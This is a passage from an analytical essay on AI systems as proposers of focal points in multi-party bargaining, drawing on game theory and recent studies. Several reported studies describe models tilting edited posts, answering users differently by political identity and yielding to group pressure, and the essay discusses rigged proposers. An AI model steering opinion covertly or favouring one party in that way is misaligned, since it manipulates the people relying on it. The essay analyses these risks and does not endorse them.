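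In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human. Being left out of deals explained some of the difference, but most of it came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI" in their opening proposals. The gap persisted over ten rounds with the same partners, even in deals that all three players accepted.

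It made little difference whether the instructions described the AI players as independent or as acting for people. A group that sent an AI to negotiate might therefore get a smaller share than one that sent a person, even if the two negotiated equally well. An AI that only proposed a plan wouldn't be asking for a share of its own, so people would have less reason to treat it as a rival.

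## Whether one proposal can hold against rivals and second requests

Suppose the three groups in the valley all accept an AI's proposal of S. A shared future has to last for years, and the groups will have many chances to change their minds. Their agreement has to pass four separate tests:

| Test of stability | The agreement fails if |
|---|---|
| Leaving alone | One party does better by departing while the others stay |
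| Leaving together | Several parties all do better by departing at the same time |
| Asking again | A disappointed party can get a new proposal that the others will heed |
| Changing the proposer | A new AI model or a new leader makes people stop expecting one another to keep the agreement |

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their behavior alone, but people may still gain by changing together. On Myerson's aggressive island, a person who becomes friendly alone gains nothing, but if two people become friendly together, each one's payoff rises from 20 to 50.

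No two groups can gain by dropping S together, because a plan for the valley needs all three to agree. If any two groups could put a plan into effect, A and B would drop S for T, gaining 3 each and leaving C with 1. So whether a proposal is stable can depend on the voting rule.

### Asking again

Myerson's oracle answers each question only once because the loser of a coin toss would want another toss. If he could insist on one, so could the loser of the second, and the dispute might never end.

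Myerson doesn't apply this to AI, but it is easy to do so. Anyone can ask a language model the same question again, reword it or try a different model. Suppose an AI chooses at random among P, Q and R, and proposes P. Groups B and C would get 6 each, but a new draw would give them 7 on average. Whichever plan the AI draws, two of the three groups will want another draw. They would have less reason to ask again if it proposed S, which already gives every group 7.

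The groups could also ask in private and publish only the answers they like. If each answer is equally likely to be P, Q or R, a group that asks three times has a 70% chance of getting its favourite at least once. With five attempts, the chance is 87%.

### How much models' judgements change

Real models are more consistent than that, but how much more depends on what changes between one request and the next. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers measured how often a model's verdict on who was at fault changed:

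| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A line meant to persuade, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The request itself, with the story alone and no instructions | 55.0% |

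The last figure is probably too high, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and even people often disagreed on how to sort them. Still, retelling a story from another viewpoint changed far more verdicts than chance variation would explain. Verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. If this carries over to choices among futures, models will be least consistent where the reasons don't favour any one option, which is where people would most need a single proposal.

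Attempts to influence a verdict can backfire. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him.

Newer models have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points more likely to endorse an action when that meant answering "no" than "yes". The newest models weren't consistently better, though Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at its highest reasoning setting.

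But Huang also found that the models had fairly stable views despite these biases. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's result for free-form replies is compatible with this, because they gave the models a story without asking for a decision. The groups in the valley would do well to ask the AI for a decision and let it answer in its own words.

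Models' broad political leanings also seem steadier than their verdicts on particular cases. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models took part in multi-stage role-play conversations, and none moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point conservative-to-liberal scale. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) prompted nine models in five different ways on 24 political issues, and some positions changed while others stayed fixed. But a group that wants P instead of S only needs to change one specific recommendation.

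Human arbitrators have this problem too. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) cites research showing that people's moral judgements shift with the wording of a question and the order of the cases. But a model that starts each conversation afresh would not notice, as a person would, that someone was asking the same question fifty times.

Private conversations may be especially risky. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the more capable models resisted a majority but gave way to a unanimous group. If the same is true in negotiations, a group could most easily get a favourable answer by talking to the AI without the other groups present.

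The groups could adopt the oracle's rule by agreeing on the question, the model and its settings, running the model once in public, and ignoring any later answer. A disappointed group could still ask again, but it would gain nothing unless the others acted on the new answer. But a ban on appeals would also leave mistakes uncorrected. If the AI had misread a map of the valley, all three groups might want to reopen the question. They could allow appeals based on new facts and refuse those based on disappointment, but someone would have to decide which kind each appeal was.

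### When the model or the leader changes

AI companies also change their models, sometimes without changing the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

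*Do LLMs Have Values* (2026) compared successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The values they expressed became more tightly clustered in later generations, but training also moved the centre of the cluster. Later models may therefore be more consistent from one request to the next and still give different answers from earlier ones.

This needn't undo an existing agreement. The groups are coordinating on the text of S, which stays the same when the model changes, so they can ignore a newer model's assessment of it. Similarly, Myerson's islanders ignore a former leader's announcements because everyone expects everyone else to ignore them.

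The difficulty comes when the text doesn't cover a case, such as a drought. If the groups have agreed to let the AI interpret S, a new version of the AI may interpret it differently. The groups could first compare the two versions using Kaplan's method. He compares two samples from the same model to see how much its answers vary by chance before looking for differences between versions.

A change of leader is easier to handle if no group can gain by abandoning the agreement on its own. A new leader of group B may dislike S, but abandoning it alone would reduce B's payoff from 7 to 2. The other groups might still worry that she doesn't understand this, so it would help if she endorsed S publicly when she took over.

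### Rival proposals

People may also hear several proposals at once. Suppose one AI proposes P and another proposes Q, and each group independently follows the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Two groups match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. All three match with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. The table shows how much the more popular proposal has to dominate:

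| Chance of following the more popular proposal | Two parties match | Three match | Ten match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 68% | 52% | 11% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Different models often give the same answers, so there may be fewer rival proposals than there are systems. People also don't choose independently if they can see which proposal is ahead. Group B prefers Q, but if each of the other groups has a 60% chance of backing P, B does better on average by backing P (3.44) than Q (3.12). It should therefore back P, which makes P even more popular. But at 55%, B does better by backing Q (3.42) than P (3.21). A proposal with a small lead may therefore never win over the people it disfavours.

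The remedy of agreeing beforehand on which AI to consult creates another mixed-motive game, because each group will want the system whose values suit it. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differ systematically in how they weigh values such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Myerson, following the political scientist Russell Hardin, similarly describes choosing a constitution as a coordination game that determines how people will settle all the others.

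Choosing a system can still be easier than choosing a plan, because there may be three systems and thousands of possible plans. One choice of system can also cover many later decisions, so a group that loses one decision may win the next. The groups would have less reason to hold out if, like Torges's AI developers, they didn't yet know whom each choice would favour.

That last advantage is easy to lose with AI. Nobody can consult the winner of a chess tournament before it is played, but the groups can ask every AI what it would propose and then argue for the one whose answer they like. They would do better to choose an AI before they know what question they will ask it.

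Rivals can also share the work. Myerson's islanders could obey one leader in the north and another in the south, provided they all know where the border is. Without a clear division, the result could be much worse. Myerson describes two groups of islanders who each hope to become the upper class and fight over every prize until one side backs down. Supporters of two AI systems might similarly refuse to concede even a small decision for fear of losing all the later ones.

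### Precedent

Once people have followed an agreement for a while, their past behaviour becomes a focal point. In his notes on Schelling, Myerson says that precedent, like mediation, influences bargaining even when people can talk freely.

Precedent can also support behaviour that no single suggestion could. In Myerson's example, two people play one game and then another. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, they get 3 each if both are friendly and 2 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The second game has the same payoffs, except that they get 5 each if both are friendly, and a player who alone is aggressive gets 4.

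If the first game were the only one, both players would be aggressive. But suppose each expects the other to be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. A player who is aggressive in the first game then gains 2 immediately but loses 3 later, so both stay friendly. If the second game might not happen, they stay friendly only when the chance that it will happen is at least two-thirds. Agreements of this kind therefore depend on people expecting to deal with each other again.

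Precedent also protects an agreement from new proposals. Suppose the groups have backed S for years when an AI proposes P, and each group expects the other two either to switch together or to stay together. A should switch only if it thinks the others are more than 42% likely to, and B and C only if they think it more than 56% likely. Even if a new plan were worth 8 to every group, each should switch only if it thinks the others are more than 45% likely to. A public meeting could easily convince the groups that the others will switch to a plan everyone prefers, but persuading B and C to give up S for P would be much harder.

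### Why people fight over small breaches

Myerson's neighbours fight over the bush in their fence because they fear losing the whole field, which shows why an agreement can depend on details that hardly matter in themselves. If each collects $200 worth of fruit a day on his own side and the fight costs him $1 a day, he does better to keep fighting. In Myerson's model, the fight can continue as long as it costs each neighbour less than everything he expects to keep by not giving in.

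Schelling's example is a retreating army that reaches a river. Both sides may expect it to make a stand there, because no other line is as conspicuous. If the army gives up the river, nobody can tell where it will stop, and the enemy may expect it to keep retreating.

This is a reason for an AI to propose limits that everyone can recognise. If S bans building below the mill road, a single new house there is plainly a breach, and the other groups will know that everyone has seen it. If S allows "limited building near the river", each new house could start an argument about whether the agreement still holds. The groups could ask the AI to rule quickly on unclear cases. They would also need to agree that losing such a ruling doesn't weaken a group's other claims, since the neighbours keep fighting for fear that a loss would weaken theirs.

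### Making a clash less costly

Even with these precautions, people may make incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement changes what happens when they do so that, however the bargaining goes, nobody is worse off than they would have been without it, though it doesn't settle whose demand was right.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default the representatives will raise armies, and if both demand the desert there will be a war. The countries instead agree to instruct them not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

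| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies | What the representatives count it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −5, and every other result stays the same. The countries can see that this is an improvement without estimating how likely a clash is or agreeing on who deserves the desert.

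The pretence in the last column is essential. If the representatives treated a clash as worth 1, each would always do better by demanding the desert, so both countries would get 1. Aliceland would object if it had expected Bobbesia to back down, which would have given Aliceland 2.

The arrangement works only if each country's instructions are binding, visible to the other, and conditional on the other giving matching instructions. Otherwise one could secretly raise an army and get 5, leaving the other with −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a simpler kind of commitment, in which others can detect a broken promise by watching what happens. The representatives must also play the new game as they would have played the old one, which seems reasonable for two games with the same structure but isn't guaranteed.

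Making a clash less harmful must also not tempt anyone to demand more. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. In the valley, when a clash leaves each group with 2, A should insist on P instead of accepting Q only if the others are more than 57% likely to give way. If the groups agreed on an interim plan worth 3 to each of them in case of a clash, the threshold would fall to 50%. To prevent this, they would have to bargain as if the interim plan were worth only 2. People would find that hard, but they might be able to build it into AI delegates whose instructions everyone can inspect.

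DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or their developers could rule out such arrangements by making rigid commitments too early. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), he and two colleagues describe programs that keep their original demands but look for a better outcome if those demands clash. The paper gives conditions under which each party would want to use such a program. DiGiovanni now says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

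The parties must also choose the same improvement, and several may be available that favour different people. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested various methods on randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common but tended to make the players' preferred improvements harder to reconcile. An AI could publicly propose one improvement. The parties would have less to lose by accepting it than by accepting somebody else's favourite future, since it would leave their original demands in place.

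## The power of whoever sets the focal point, and its limits

Most proposals help some people more than others, and the more reliably people follow a proposer, the more it matters whom the proposer favours. Salience-setting power is the ability to decide which of several stable outcomes people come to expect, and it doesn't require any means of force. If an AI proposes P for the valley instead of Q, group A gets 9 instead of 6, group B gets 6 instead of 9, and C gets 6 either way. Even under P, B does better to accept 6 than to hold out alone and get 2.

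### What the power is worth

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers how much this power could be worth. He imagines an island like the one in his fable, where a leader decides which of two peasants should claim a harvest. A peasant should be willing to pay the leader anything up to the value of the harvest for permission to claim it. A leader whose position was secure could collect that much each time two peasants met, though fear of losing the position might stop a leader from taking bribes.

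By the same reasoning, A should pay up to 3 points to get P instead of Q, and B should pay up to 3 to get Q instead. If they bid against each other, whoever controls the AI could collect nearly 3 points.

The proposer can choose from more stable plans when disagreement would be worse for the groups. Plan T gives A and B 10 each and C only 1, so C refuses it when the disagreement payoff is 2. If a drought reduces that payoff to 0, T becomes an equilibrium. When C expects the others to back T, C gets 1 by joining them and nothing by refusing. The gap between C's best and worst stable plans grows from 3 points to 8.

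A proposer who could invent new plans would have even more room. Suppose it can divide 21 points in any way that gives each group at least its disagreement payoff:

| Each group's payoff without a plan | Points the proposer can give to anyone | Most that one group can get |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 0 | 21 | 21 |

Groups that distrust a proposer can protect themselves by improving what happens if they don't agree, although a better fallback also makes each group more willing to hold out for its favourite outcome. A proposer gains power if it or its owner can make the consequences of not agreeing worse.

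The table gives upper limits, since people don't follow every proposal that points to an equilibrium. Suppose the disagreement payoff is 0 and C expects A and B to back the same option, either T or S. C does better by backing T only if the chance that they back T is above 7/8. People also turn down very unequal offers out of resentment, as many did in the Istanbul experiment.

### Bullying and broken promises

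A stable outcome can be very unfair, as the bullies and upper classes in Myerson's fable showed. Suppose half the islanders belong to an upper class and always claim the $20 prize when they meet someone from the lower class. Two people of the same class toss a coin. Upper-class islanders then average $15 a day and lower-class islanders $5. If everyone tossed coins, they would all average $10.

The class system does not reduce the total benefit, so an AI that chose plans only for their stability and total benefit would not rule it out. An AI that proposed whatever people already expected would help preserve it.

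A leader may also favour himself. Myerson notes that the islanders could replace a self-serving leader immediately if everyone could see exactly what he did. If they can see his actions only imperfectly, they may have to give something up to keep him honest. The groups in the valley would be in a similar position if they could see which plan an AI proposed but not why.

Myerson also warns about a leader who can choose the outcome later. Suppose B can spend 4 points on a canal that raises a harvest's value to A from 3 to 10. If A controls the proposer, it can wait until B has built the canal, then have the proposer award the harvest to A for nothing. B foresees this and doesn't build, so A ends up with 3. If A had bound itself to give B 5 points for the harvest, B would have built the canal and gained 1, and A would have kept 5. A does better with less power, which is why Myerson thinks even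 an absolute monarch may want to limit his own future authority.

A well-meaning AI could cause the same problem. Suppose it revises the plan every year and always divides new gains equally. The canal adds 7 points, of which B would get a third, or about 2.3. That is less than the 4 points B would have to spend, so B would not build it.

### Tilted proposals

A developer can bias an AI's proposals through its training, its instructions or the procedure in which it is used, and a government can put pressure on the developer. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claims were obviously out of place, but a slight preference for P over Q would be much harder to notice.

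*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reproduces the prompt that its researchers used in training a model to write consensus statements. The prompt includes an instruction to summarise all the participants' opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". This rule is reasonable and openly stated, but in the valley it would favour T, which A and B both like best. Whoever writes such an instruction has largely determined the outcome for C before C says anything.

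Models can also tilt texts without being asked to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve each writer's meaning, but the edited posts still leaned, for example, towards gun control and against atheism. The families mostly leaned the same way, so switching to another company's model might not remove a tilt.

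The researchers then modelled what could happen if people read one another's edited posts. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them. The AI keeps a share *m* of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by the AI's initial tilt multiplied by

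(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, the final shift is 1.9 times the initial tilt. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the tilt. The opinions were simulated, so these results show only how a small tilt could grow. If it did grow among real people, an AI that later asked the groups what they wanted would get answers that AI had already influenced.

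Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts. They ran the feature's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, then used another model to classify the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from the guideline in which X asked for "truthful and based insights" and told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives.

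An AI may also give different people different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same questions to several assistants through scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Claude refused to discuss the topics with most users but engaged more with conservatives, and the assistants' behaviour changed between versions. Groups that privately asked an assistant whether to accept a public proposal might therefore get conflicting advice.

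### Whether a tilt would change what people do

The best evidence on hidden persuasion suggests that it is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, a shift the researchers estimate would change the votes of 21% of people on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

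The hidden version had few chances to persuade anyone, because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. They still rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

A group that asks an AI to propose a plan has already raised the subject, so the open conversation is a closer comparison. But people may resist if they suspect a political motive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first suggested that it was biased against the participant's party.

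People can also think highly of an AI adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were much the same in all three cases.

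These studies tested whether AI can change what people think or choose on their own. A focal point can work without doing either. Group B may dislike P and suspect that the AI favoured A, but still back P because it expects A and C to back it. Suspicion would protect B only if it made the groups doubt that the others would follow the proposal. It might, since students were more willing to follow a neutral adviser than one who would gain from the advice. But a proposer could keep much of its power even after people stopped trusting its motives.

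### What belief in AI prediction can do

An AI might gain extra influence if people think it can foresee what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about prediction. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The experimenters told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone.

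Taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B, because the contents were already fixed. But someone who trusted the prediction might reason that people who leave Box A tend to find $3 in Box B. In the first experiment, 41% of participants left the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second, 42–45% left it in the AI conditions and 15% in the random ones. Leaving Box A meant giving up a quarter of the available money if Box B was full and all of it if Box B was empty.

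No AI had actually predicted anything. The experiments measured how often people gave up a sure gain and, in some cases, how accurate they thought the predictions were. They didn't measure how many futures people considered, so the title describes the researchers' interpretation. When the experimenters described everyday situations such as a job interview, 37% of people made the choice equivalent to giving up the sure gain after a human expert's prediction, compared with 27% after an AI's and 11% without a prediction.

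In the last experiment, people made the choice five times and learned the result after each round. Some faced an "AI" that always predicted they would take both boxes. More of them did so over time, which made the predictions more accurate. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though participants may simply have learned that Box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31% still took only Box B.

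In the valley, a believable prediction would affect choices more directly, because expecting the others to back P is a good reason to back P, even for someone who reasons perfectly. If people believe such forecasts too readily, an AI could create a focal point by claiming to describe an existing one. However, these participants had nobody to coordinate with.

### A few suppliers, and a state that can remove one

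A popular proposer is hard to replace. B gains nothing by consulting a better AI if A and C still follow the old one, so the company whose system first becomes the usual choice may keep that position even after competitors build better ones. This would be a problem in any market for proposers, and a few companies already control the most widely used chatbots. *Agora* cites a related concern that using language models to summarise public opinion could concentrate the power to interpret it.

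The power to set the focal point may belong to whoever runs the procedure rather than to the model's developer. An organisation using someone else's model could still decide who takes part, what the AI asks them and which plans they see. A reader commenting on Forethought's sketches of coordination tools compared the procedure to financial infrastructure, whose owners can shape the market.

A state can also cut off access to an AI that proposes focal points. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export control directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It understood the directive to be a response to a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses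 the method exposed were minor.

By 1 July, Fable 5 was widely available again. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI had also agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers for a time.

If the groups in the valley had relied on Fable 5 to interpret their agreement, they would have gone more than two weeks without an interpreter. They would still have had the text of S and the expectation that everyone would follow it. A group still waiting for a first proposal would have been worse off, especially if it had chosen the model because everyone already looked to it.

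The episode shows that a government can remove a proposer at short notice, but it isn't evidence that this government tried to change what a model proposed. Still, the power to block a model could give a government influence over the model's answers. The Center for Technology and Innovation, a think tank's technology programme, warns that when a company needs a government's approval to earn revenue, the government can demand concessions, including over speech. It says China's government already decides what AI products may say.

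Such influence is easier to hide when the rules are unclear. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the American approach in June as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only.

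### Options that nobody sees

An AI can influence a choice by leaving out an option. Suppose it never mentions the sixth plan, which would give every group 8. The groups might vote unanimously for S and think the AI was fair, though each gets one point less than it would under the sixth plan. They wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know about the better plan. If the AI instead favoured P, B could at least see that A got more.

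Whoever sets the focal point can influence the choice without meaning to. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an adviser that misunderstands which options are available. It may interpret the list too narrowly and overlook some options, or too broadly and recommend something that isn't on it, as when someone wants a paper from an economics journal and the AI suggests one from a political science journal. Even if the adviser's recommendations are consistent, an observer can't always infer its objective from them.

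Minority views are especially likely to disappear when AI summarises opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several models on summarising opinions from people in the United States, 1,000 on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries can depend on the order in which the AI receives the opinions, and warns against reaching a consensus too early.

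The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minority opinions extra weight, but its groups had only five members, who could each see whether the statement reflected their view. In a group of 1,000, a person whose idea was left out may reasonably assume that few others shared it. The AI could publish every option it received and explain why it dropped any of them, but that still wouldn't reveal options that neither the people nor the AI had thought of.

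### Agreements that harm outsiders

An agreement that suits every party can still harm outsiders, as price-fixing does. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 18 that day, but they then compete and earn 2 a day each from then on. If there is always a chance δ that they will still be in business the next day, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

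10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

Several lower prices could also be stable, so the shops need a way to settle on one price. If they can't discuss it openly, a shared pricing system could lead them to the high price by recommending it. The algorithm that advised producers to hold back their output shows that this danger is real.

The commenter on Forethought's sketches pointed out that the same tools support both cooperation and collusion. Myerson suggests that a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may depend on having a safe place where its members can meet their leaders, because otherwise they have little reason to trust promises of future rewards. A confidential AI mediator might let them build that trust without meeting. Some of the same features could also help people resist a tyrant, who stays in power partly by making them too suspicious of one another to act together.

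Open proposals are safer in this respect, because outsiders can read and challenge them. But price-fixers can coordinate on a proposal that outsiders never see, as long as it is common knowledge among themselves. So a rule requiring an AI's proposals to be public would have to cover private groups whose agreements affect other people, and it would remove some of the confidentiality that makes mediators useful in honest negotiations.

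### Open procedures and lotteries

An obvious first remedy for tilted proposals is to publish the procedure. Tsirtsis and colleagues found the guideline behind Grok's imbalance because X had published its instructions. Publication wouldn't reveal a tilt that came from training, as the tilts in the edited posts probably did, but people could still look for one in the results. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's output, so independent auditors can search for it.

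The groups could do a simple audit themselves by giving the AI the same five plans with A's and B's names and payoffs exchanged. If it proposed P the first time, it should now propose Q, which gives B the same advantage in its new position. An AI that favours A by name would fail this test. But the test wouldn't detect a bias based on the groups' circumstances, such as a preference for farming over fishing, and the groups would have to run it many times to distinguish bias from chance.

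In a lottery, the AI doesn't choose the winner, so nobody has a reason to bribe it for a particular result. But the groups still have a reason to influence which options are in the draw. With a disagreement payoff of 0, T would be acceptable, and adding it to a draw among P, Q and R would reduce C's average payoff from 7 to 5.5 and raise A's and B's to 7.75. A lottery therefore works best after the groups have agreed what an option must offer each of them, and it works only if they refuse a second draw.

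### More than one proposer

The groups could also consult several AI systems. Without a rule for choosing among the answers, they might follow different ones and end up with no shared plan. Such a rule can also limit any one system's influence, though it has other drawbacks.

Suppose an honest system proposes S 80% of the time, and otherwise names a plan that no other system names. A rigged system always proposes P. The table compares four rules:

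| Rule | S wins if all are honest | S wins if one is rigged | P wins if one is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a single system | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Ask three and draw one answer at random | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Ask three and follow a plan that two name | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| Ask three and follow a plan that all name | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The third rule looks best, but with one rigged system it leaves the groups without a plan 36% of the time. The last rule gives every system a veto, so the rigged one can block any plan. A single system always produces a proposal but gives its owner complete control. Adding more proposers spreads the power but makes it less certain that one plan will stand out.

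The groups could combine two rules by following any plan that two systems name and drawing at random if no two agree. The rigged system's plan would then win only 12% of the time. But every group has to understand each extra step and expect the others to follow it. The figures also assume that honest systems make independent mistakes. Models from different companies often have similar biases, so three of them may share one that no voting rule would remove.

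### Expiry dates, limited domains and removal

An expiry date limits how long a bad proposal can do harm, but it also gives the proposer new power at each renewal and discourages investment. If B gives up 4 points to build its canal and gains an extra point a year under the current plan, B needs at least four years to recover the 4 points. If the agreement expires after two, B has to hope that the next proposal is equally favourable. The groups could let most of the plan expire but promise that anyone who had invested under it would keep the agreed return.

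The groups could limit any one AI's power by using one for water and another for roads, just as Myerson's islanders could have separate leaders in the north and south. If each decision can move 3 points from one group to another, a single AI that made four decisions could move 12 points, while four separate AIs could move only 3 each. But the groups would lose some useful trades. If A cares most about water and B about roads, a single AI could give each group what it values most, while two AIs might split everything evenly. The groups would also have to decide which AI handles problems that involve both, such as a flooded road.

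The right to remove a proposer may be the most useful of these limits, and Myerson's 2008 model shows why a proposer might welcome it. A would-be ruler recruits captains to fight for him by promising to reward them later. If he deals with each captain separately, he can cheat some of them without the others finding out. But if the captains meet in a court where every complaint is public, he risks losing all their support by cheating any one of them, so they have more reason to trust his promises.

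In Myerson's numerical example, power brings in revenue of 90. A leader whose captains can't communicate with each other can't credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. If his captains have a court that can depose him immediately, he can compete with rivals who have up to 38. In equilibrium, each side has 30 captains, and the ruler pays them 75 of the 90. He keeps much less than an unchecked ruler would, but an unchecked ruler could not have won power against such rivals. A company that wants people to rely on its AI might similarly attract more users by giving them the power to jointly dismiss it.

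The court protects only its members, and Myerson notes that a leader may cheat outsiders without losing his courtiers' trust. If A and B brought in the AI and only they could dismiss it, it might propose T for years without risking removal. To prevent this, all three groups would need a say in whether to remove it.

The parties would also need a regular occasion to use their joint power to remove the AI. Each might privately think the AI had become unfair and still follow it because the others did. An annual public vote would let them all stop following it together. If one party could remove the AI alone, it could threaten to do so to get better proposals. Anthropic's demand after the June directive addresses part of this problem: it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair and clear process set out in law.

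### When the limits are focal too

People can set limits on a proposer even if it is powerful enough to coordinate all of them. The same kind of expectation that makes Myerson's islanders obey a leader can make them ignore him once he has lost an election or exceeded his authority.

Suppose the groups agree that no plan may give anyone less than 6, and a drought then reduces the disagreement payoff to 0. The AI proposes T. If A expects B and C to keep to the limit and back S, A gets 7 by also backing S and nothing by backing T. A should back T only if it thinks the chance that both B and C will back T is above 7/17, or about 41%. C, as before, would have to be more than 87.5% sure that the other two will back T. The limit holds because each group expects the others to keep to it, just as T would hold if everyone expected T.

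Like the retreating army's river, such a limit must be clear enough that everyone can recognise a violation. "At least 6 for each group" would work better than "a fair share for each group". The groups should also set it before they know which proposal it will exclude, since A and B would be much less willing to adopt it once T was available.

A and B may still be tempted, because both prefer T to S, but Myerson's account of constitutions gives them a reason to resist. He thinks a written constitution restrains a leader when his supporters would see a violation as a sign that he might cheat them too. Likewise, an AI that can ignore C's protection could later ignore A's or B's.
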